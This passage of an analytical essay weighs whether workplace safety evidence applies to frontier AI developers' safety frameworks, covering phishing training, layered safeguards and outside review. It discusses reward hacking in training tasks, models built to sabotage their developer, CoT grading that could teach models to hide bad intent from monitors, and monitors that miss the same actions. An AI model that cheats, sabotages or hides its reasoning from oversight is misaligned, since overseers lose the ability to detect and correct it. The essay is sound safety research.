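| Threshold for automated AI research | A model that can replace an entry-level remote researcher | A model that can fit two years of AI progress into one |
| Evidence at that threshold | A case that Anthropic had made the risk acceptable | No such commitment, though Anthropic recommends a "strong argument" industry-wide |
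| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Covered | Removed |

Anthropic worried about pausing alone. It also argued that the old policy gave a company a reason to decide that its model fell just short of a threshold, because declaring that the model had crossed it could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that fixed levels were meant to bind the company, or at least make it admit when it broke a commitment. Under the new policy, Anthropic has to make a strong argument that its models are safe, but it also decides whether the argument is strong. Mowshowitz concludes that the policy is a plan rather than a set of commitments, and that it depends on trust.

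GovAI's reviewers disliked Anthropic's rewritten policy at first but came to view it more favorably. They note that a footnote in the old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors didn't match them. They had thought a pause unlikely anyway, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise that nobody will keep. They also value the new risk reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. They still worry that Anthropic is evaluating its own work and that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

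Both sides have a point. The old promise was weaker than many people thought, but it gave outsiders a definite commitment to hold Anthropic to. The policy now contains fewer definite commitments, so complying with it is also weaker evidence of safety.

Anthropic has kept other promises. It left its ASL-3 protections in place when it rewrote the policy, and it has published the risk reports it promised, including ones in February and August 2026.

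Outside testing has been less consistent. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released the model without submitting it to AISI, the first time the company had bypassed the institute. This doesn't appear to break Anthropic's policy, which requires outside review only in narrow circumstances.

### Indirect evidence on staff training

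None of the large phishing trials took place at an AI developer, and the 2026 incidents give only indirect evidence about training at these companies. In those incidents, some trained specialists made poor decisions about warnings they had seen. For example, OpenAI's on-call staff correctly traced the June alert to a cybersecurity test but still advised letting the test run.

Anthropic reports a similar problem with the practice tasks it uses in model training. Some tasks can only be solved by cheating, or reward a model for cheating, which the company thinks makes models more willing to misbehave elsewhere. Automated monitors flagged faulty tasks, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the warnings as false alarms, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. By spring 2026, problems were arriving faster than staff could handle them. In April, Anthropic froze changes to the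 tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks for repair.

A general security course probably wouldn't have helped in either case, because the staff were already looking at the right warning. Practice with realistic alerts might have helped. Both companies responded mainly by changing rules and systems. OpenAI introduced its 30-minute limit, and Anthropic tightened the criteria for dismissing a flag.

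A developer could test whether practice helps responders by slipping recorded alerts from past incidents into their normal queue, much as employers send simulated phishing emails. If the developer randomly chose which responders practiced first, it could compare how often each group stopped dangerous tests and interrupted harmless ones.

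## Does the workplace evidence apply to frontier AI developers?

The evidence from ordinary workplaces suggests an argument against relying on frontier safety frameworks:

1. Administrative controls reduce ordinary incidents only modestly.
2. Frontier safety frameworks depend on administrative controls for some severe risks.
3. Severe risks tolerate fewer failures than ordinary ones.
4. So the frameworks protect less than they appear to.

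Nobody seems to have published the argument in quite this form. Researchers who compare frontier AI with other fields usually choose aviation or nuclear power, and rarely office work.

### How much depends on people

The first premise is too broad. It fits general security courses and the lessons people see after clicking on a simulated phishing email, which cut clicks by only 1.7 percentage points in the largest trial. Other administrative controls have done better. Theft fell by 22% in restaurants whose managers got weekly reports of suspicious sales, and eye injuries nearly disappeared at a metalworking site that fired people who refused to wear goggles. In both places, someone could see who was breaking the rules, so a more defensible premise is that telling people what to do achieves little unless somebody checks whether they do it.

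The second premise is true of fewer risks than a skeptic might expect. Anthropic's classifiers automatically block help with weapons, but people still decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, whether an alert justifies stopping a test, and which colleagues can access the weights.

Malicious insiders are the clearest case. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, quote Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which placed "sophisticated insiders" outside the company's ASL-3 standard because stopping them would take more security investment than it had made. If technical security can't stop such a person, the company has to rely more on vetting, monitoring and colleagues who notice something odd. Delaney and colleagues doubt that even world-class personnel security could remove the risk. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes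 that the US government sponsor security clearances and share intelligence about insider threats. This would strengthen developers' administrative controls, but developers would still depend on them.

### One success out of fifty

The third premise is about how many mistakes an organization can afford. Suppose an attacker sends a phishing email to 50 employees, any one of whom could let him in. Each has a 10% chance of being deceived, about the typical failure rate in one campaign at UC San Diego Health. If *p* is each person's chance and *n* is the number of people, then

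chance that at least one is deceived = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 50 people each have a 10% chance of making a mistake, an attacker who needs only one mistake has a 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%, chance of success. If training achieves the 1.7-point reduction that Ho and colleagues found, each person's chance falls to 8.3%, but the attacker's chance falls only to 98.7%. The training prevents about one in six individual mistakes but fewer than one in a hundred successful attacks. To push the attacker's chance below 5%, the company would have to reduce each employee's chance to about 0.1%.

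Employees' decisions are not quite independent of each other, although the formula assumes they are, because everyone receives the same email and some emails are much more convincing than others. In the hospital trial, the least successful email fooled 1.8% of recipients and the most successful fooled 30.8%. Sent to 50 people, the first would still have about a 60% chance of fooling someone, and the second would almost certainly succeed. An attacker who doesn't know how convincing his email is therefore has a somewhat lower chance of success than 99.5%. The chance is also lower if the security team can delete the email after an employee reports it and before anyone clicks.

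The number of people matters more than the training:

| People who could let the attacker in | Each has a 10% chance of being deceived | Each has an 8.3% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| 5 | 41% | 35% |
| 1 | 10% | 8.3% |

Cutting the number of people with sensitive access from 50 to 5 helps a developer far more than training all 50. Training also becomes more useful once the group is small.

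### When a small gain matters

A weak control can still be worth having when an attacker must defeat several safeguards. For example, an attacker might have to deceive one particular employee into requesting access to the weights and one particular colleague into approving it. If the chance of deceiving each is 10%, the attack succeeds 1% of the time. Lowering each chance to 8.3% cuts the success rate to 0.69%, a reduction of almost a third.

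This also assumes that safeguards fail independently, which here may make the company look safer than it is. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, all ten fail together one time in ten billion. If they always fail in the same conditions, they fail together 10% of the time, and having ten gives no more protection than having one.

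Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often safeguards miss the same actions, using 560 actions by AI agents that should have been blocked. Two AI models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of them. If their errors were independent, both would have missed the same action about 1.1% of the time, but this happened 5.2% of the time. When Yang paired one of the judges with a set of fixed rules, both missed only 1.3%, close to what independence predicts. Nobody in the test was trying to get past the safeguards, and a real attacker would look for actions that both miss. Still, the result supports combining different kinds of safeguards over adding more of the same kind. *SAGE* (2026), a proposed design for layered safeguards, also calls independence "an engineering aspiration, not a default fact".

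This gives developers a reason to keep people involved. A human reviewer may catch what an AI monitor misses, as happened when the maintainer refused malicious code from Claude Mythos 5. However, Yang didn't test people, and people and software can fail for the same reason. An approaching release date might lead a company to shorten its tests, loosen a filter and rush a sign-off all at once. Dung and Mai list unwillingness to accept a "safety tax", meaning what a developer gives up to make a system safe, among the failures that many techniques could share.

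So the third premise holds for outcomes but not for individual controls. One goal in traditional safety planning is that "no single failure shall cause loss of life", according to Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. A company that meets this goal can withstand one deceived employee or one missed alert, but not the failure of all its safeguards at once.

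### Why developers could do better than an office

UC San Diego Health had to train almost 20,000 people, most of whom had little to do with security. A developer may need only a few dozen people to handle its weights or respond to its most serious alerts, and many of them are already experts. It can give them hours of practice at their specific task. Practice of this kind has worked elsewhere. For example, nearly eight hours of driver training was associated with 40% lower odds of injury. UC San Diego Health's training was a web page that half of readers closed within ten seconds, so it is a poor guide to what hours of practice could achieve.

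Software also avoids the attention problem that undermined the phishing lessons. A developer can run a classifier that applies the same check to every exchange, while an employer can't watch every decision an employee makes about a document.

Model training has an even bigger advantage because a developer can give the same thousand prompts to a model before and after a change, repeat the test as often as it likes, and discard the change if it doesn't help, whereas an employer can't return an employee to how she was before a course and send her the same email again. A developer can also deliberately build bad models to see whether its checks find them. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) did this at Anthropic with three models trained to sabotage the company. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three and didn't flag two harmless models.

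Developers also use several layers of security. A thief who deceives one employee may still need a second person's approval, and then enough time to copy the model weights over a connection the developer has deliberately slowed.

These are strong reasons not to apply the phishing results to classifiers or model training, but weaker reasons not to apply them to decisions that people make. Treutlein and colleagues' result is also limited because the saboteurs were not trying to hide and there were only three. An audit that detects half of such models would still catch all three one time in eight.

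### A rule that experts didn't manage to follow

Expert staff can fail too, as a mistake at two leading developers shows. Developers want to read a model's chain of thought for signs that it intends to misbehave. They should therefore hide this reasoning from the software that scores the model's work during reinforcement learning. Otherwise, the model may learn to write reasoning that earns a good score and to leave out any sign of bad intent.

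Anthropic accidentally exposed the reasoning in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The same error had affected two earlier models without anyone noticing. A separate error had already exposed a much smaller share of the reasoning from one of those models.

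Redwood Research, an AI safety group, contrasted this with OpenAI, which seemed to have avoided the mistake. OpenAI then built a system to detect the mistake, which showed that OpenAI had made it too. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports no clear harm but says that effects that are harder to measure can't be ruled out. Redwood's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees, and estimates that the evidence removes about 80% of the concern the lapse would otherwise have raised.

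The direct harm was therefore probably small. Redwood also notes that Anthropic didn't rely much on reading its models' reasoning when it assessed their risk, so these lapses may not reflect how well it carries out more important safeguards. But they happened even though the staff were experts and the rule was simple to state. Redwood guesses that many teams were building training tasks in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them. If so, the lapses fit the evidence on diversity programs, which worked better once an employer made someone responsible for results.

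Checking a small sample would probably have found the larger error. Redwood suggests inspecting 100 random samples of what the scoring software receives. If 8% of samples are faulty, this inspection has an over 99.9% chance of finding at least one, provided the inspector knows what to look for. The smaller error affected fewer than one sample in 10,000, so the same inspection would have at most a 1% chance of finding it. OpenAI's automated search is better suited to faults that rare. Redwood estimates that a fairly reliable process would take a couple of weeks of one person's time, though it calls its account of what happened inside Anthropic speculation.

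### Where developers may do worse

The people who attack a developer may be much more skilled than those who attack a typical office. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* describes a study that picked 200 software flaws at random and applied them to four imaginary firms. Basic security controls at least partly dealt with 98.5% of the flaws that affected the firms. According to the review, the controls would probably protect much less in practice, because real attackers choose the flaws that work best. Attackers can also keep trying. At UC San Diego Health, 56% of staff fell for at least one of eight monthly phishing emails, and a government that wants a model's weights could continue for longer than eight months.

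Commercial pressure is another reason for doubt. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) summarizes Jonas Schuett's argument that pausing development is so expensive that companies have a strong incentive to comply superficially. According to the paper, he proposes an internal audit team to check whether a developer keeps its own commitments. A developer might gain a lead over its competitors by ignoring its framework, which is more than the small convenience an office usually gains by ignoring its AI policy.

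Developers don't always give in to this pressure. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified in Musk v. Altman that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to models, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring. Sign-off can therefore be effective when the people who give it can refuse. Competition can also raise standards. GovAI points out that Anthropic's current policy requires it to make a significant effort to match a competitor's protections if they are more effective and cost about the same.

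Developers also mostly judge their own safeguards, and they have had few disasters from which to learn that they were wrong. A large employer sees enough phishing clicks each month to notice if its training is failing, but nobody can learn about catastrophes this way. Even if the chance of an AI catastrophe were 20% a year, there would be about a 50% chance of going three years without one. The absence of a catastrophe since the first framework in 2023 is therefore weak evidence that the frameworks work. Near misses, such as the break-ins during security tests in 2026, are much more useful evidence.

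These reasons support a narrower conclusion than the skeptic's. The frameworks probably protect less than they appear to against insiders, missed alerts, wrong decisions about thresholds and procedural mistakes in training, but the workplace evidence gives little reason to trust classifiers less.

### Lessons from safety-critical industries

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, are among the strongest supporters of borrowing from other fields. They work on safety assurance, the study of how to show that dangerous systems are safe enough, and think its lessons apply to frontier AI. They mainly object that developers' safety cases concentrate on the moment of release. They argue that an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful choices throughout its design, and that a developer likewise can't show that a model is safe just by testing the finished product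 and finding no problem.

They also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case only serves to approve what the company has already decided to do. This is close to what sociologists call decoupling. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has criticized safety cases for their effect on how people reason, and thinks developers should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that making a good safety case largely involves collecting evidence about risks throughout development.

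Researchers disagree more sharply about organizational culture. Feakins and colleagues read an earlier paper by Hilton and others as implying that arguments about culture and staff training matter only for less capable AI systems. They suggest that these arguments matter more for capable systems, because a capable system that nobody fully understands needs a careful organization around it. The events of 2026 fit their view, since OpenAI's staff had warnings and let the tests continue. But Feakins and colleagues don't measure how much a better culture reduces incidents, and workplace researchers have little evidence on this either.

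Ziosi and colleagues are more doubtful that the workplace evidence applies. They accept the usual ranking of safeguards, with safe design at the top, but find it hard to apply to AI. Filtering dangerous material from the training data, which looks like safe design, seems to work for some complex scientific knowledge but not for simpler tendencies such as toxic language. They also note that engineers developed safety cases for mature technology. A safety case can't rule out unknown risks, so it may give a false sense of safety when the technology changes quickly.

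Both groups have a point. Developers can use the methods of aviation and nuclear power, but they can't assume the same results, because those industries' track record depends on decades of experience with systems that change slowly. The methods also don't help a company that lacks a reason to use them, just as knowing the signs of phishing doesn't help an employee who clicks in a hurry. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and calls for stronger incentives and accountability.

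### Report failures instead of completion

Delaney and colleagues propose indicators for reports on the internal use of AI. For AI monitors, they ask what share of known bad behavior the monitor catches and how often it raises false alarms. For phishing and other attempts to manipulate staff, they ask whether employees receive training and can confidentially report that they think they are being targeted, but not how well either measure works. Developers could start by testing their phishing defenses as they would their AI monitors, and publishing how many employees fell for a realistic test, how many reported it and how quickly.

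Outside reviewers could check the figures, but they would need to do the right kind of review. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) distinguishes reviews of whether a company follows its framework from reviews of whether the framework is adequate. A compliance review could confirm that every employee took a course without assessing whether the course helped.

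These numbers take more work to produce than a completion rate, because staff have to create realistic tests, keep them up to date and label the results. A company could also improve its figures by making the tests easier, so it would have to report how hard they were.

The main objection to disclosing detailed failure rates is that they would help attackers. Delaney and colleagues therefore want developers to send information about insider threats to regulators in a confidential annex. This is sensible, but the public would then depend on regulators who may lack the expertise to judge the information. Sharing it with outside reviewers also has risks. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They suggest vetting reviewers and recording which files they open.

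### Test people and systems without warning

Besides replaying old alerts to responders, a developer could test other staff with unannounced drills, such as a fake request for access to model weights. As with the alerts, the developer should choose at random who gets extra practice or a new procedure first. The drills should include legitimate requests too, because otherwise someone who refuses everything would get a perfect score.

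Small teams make this harder. Ho and colleagues calculated that they needed 2,095 people per group to reliably detect a difference of five percentage points. A developer has far fewer people on call, so it could detect only large effects. For a good chance of showing that practice cuts wrong decisions from 50% to 25%, it would need about 60 responses per group, and more if the same few people gave them all. Several developers could pool their results, but they would have to agree on the drills and share some embarrassing data.

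Drills also take time and cause stress, and too many could teach staff to assume that every alert is a test. UC San Diego Health told employees that their results would not affect their jobs, and developers could do the same. A more serious concern is that testing a safeguard could mean withholding protection from a comparison group when the risk is severe. A company can avoid this by keeping every existing safeguard in both groups and testing an additional one in only one group. A simulated attack also does no damage if someone fails to stop it.

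### Don't rely on an administrative control alone

For a severe risk, a developer should assume that someone will eventually ignore an alert, approve a bad request or forget a rule, and check whether anything else would prevent the harm. If an employee's configuration mistake could let a test reach the internet, the developer needs a separate block. Yang's results suggest that this second safeguard should work differently from the first.

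These measures slow research. Agents without internet access can't download tools, staff have to wait for approvals, and automatic halts interrupt harmless work. Competitors that skip these measures may move faster, which is why Anthropic leaves some of its strongest security measures as recommendations to the whole industry. GovAI thinks that, by this reasoning, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

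Technical controls also can't replace every human decision. Software can't settle whether the remaining risk from a model is acceptable, and an engineer has to be able to change the safeguards when they break. In these cases the developer still has to rely on administrative controls, but it can require approval from several people, including at least one with no stake in the release, and keep a record that outsiders can inspect. For decisions that could lead to severe harm, the developer can also choose the option that is easier to reverse, such as delaying a release while it gathers more evidence.
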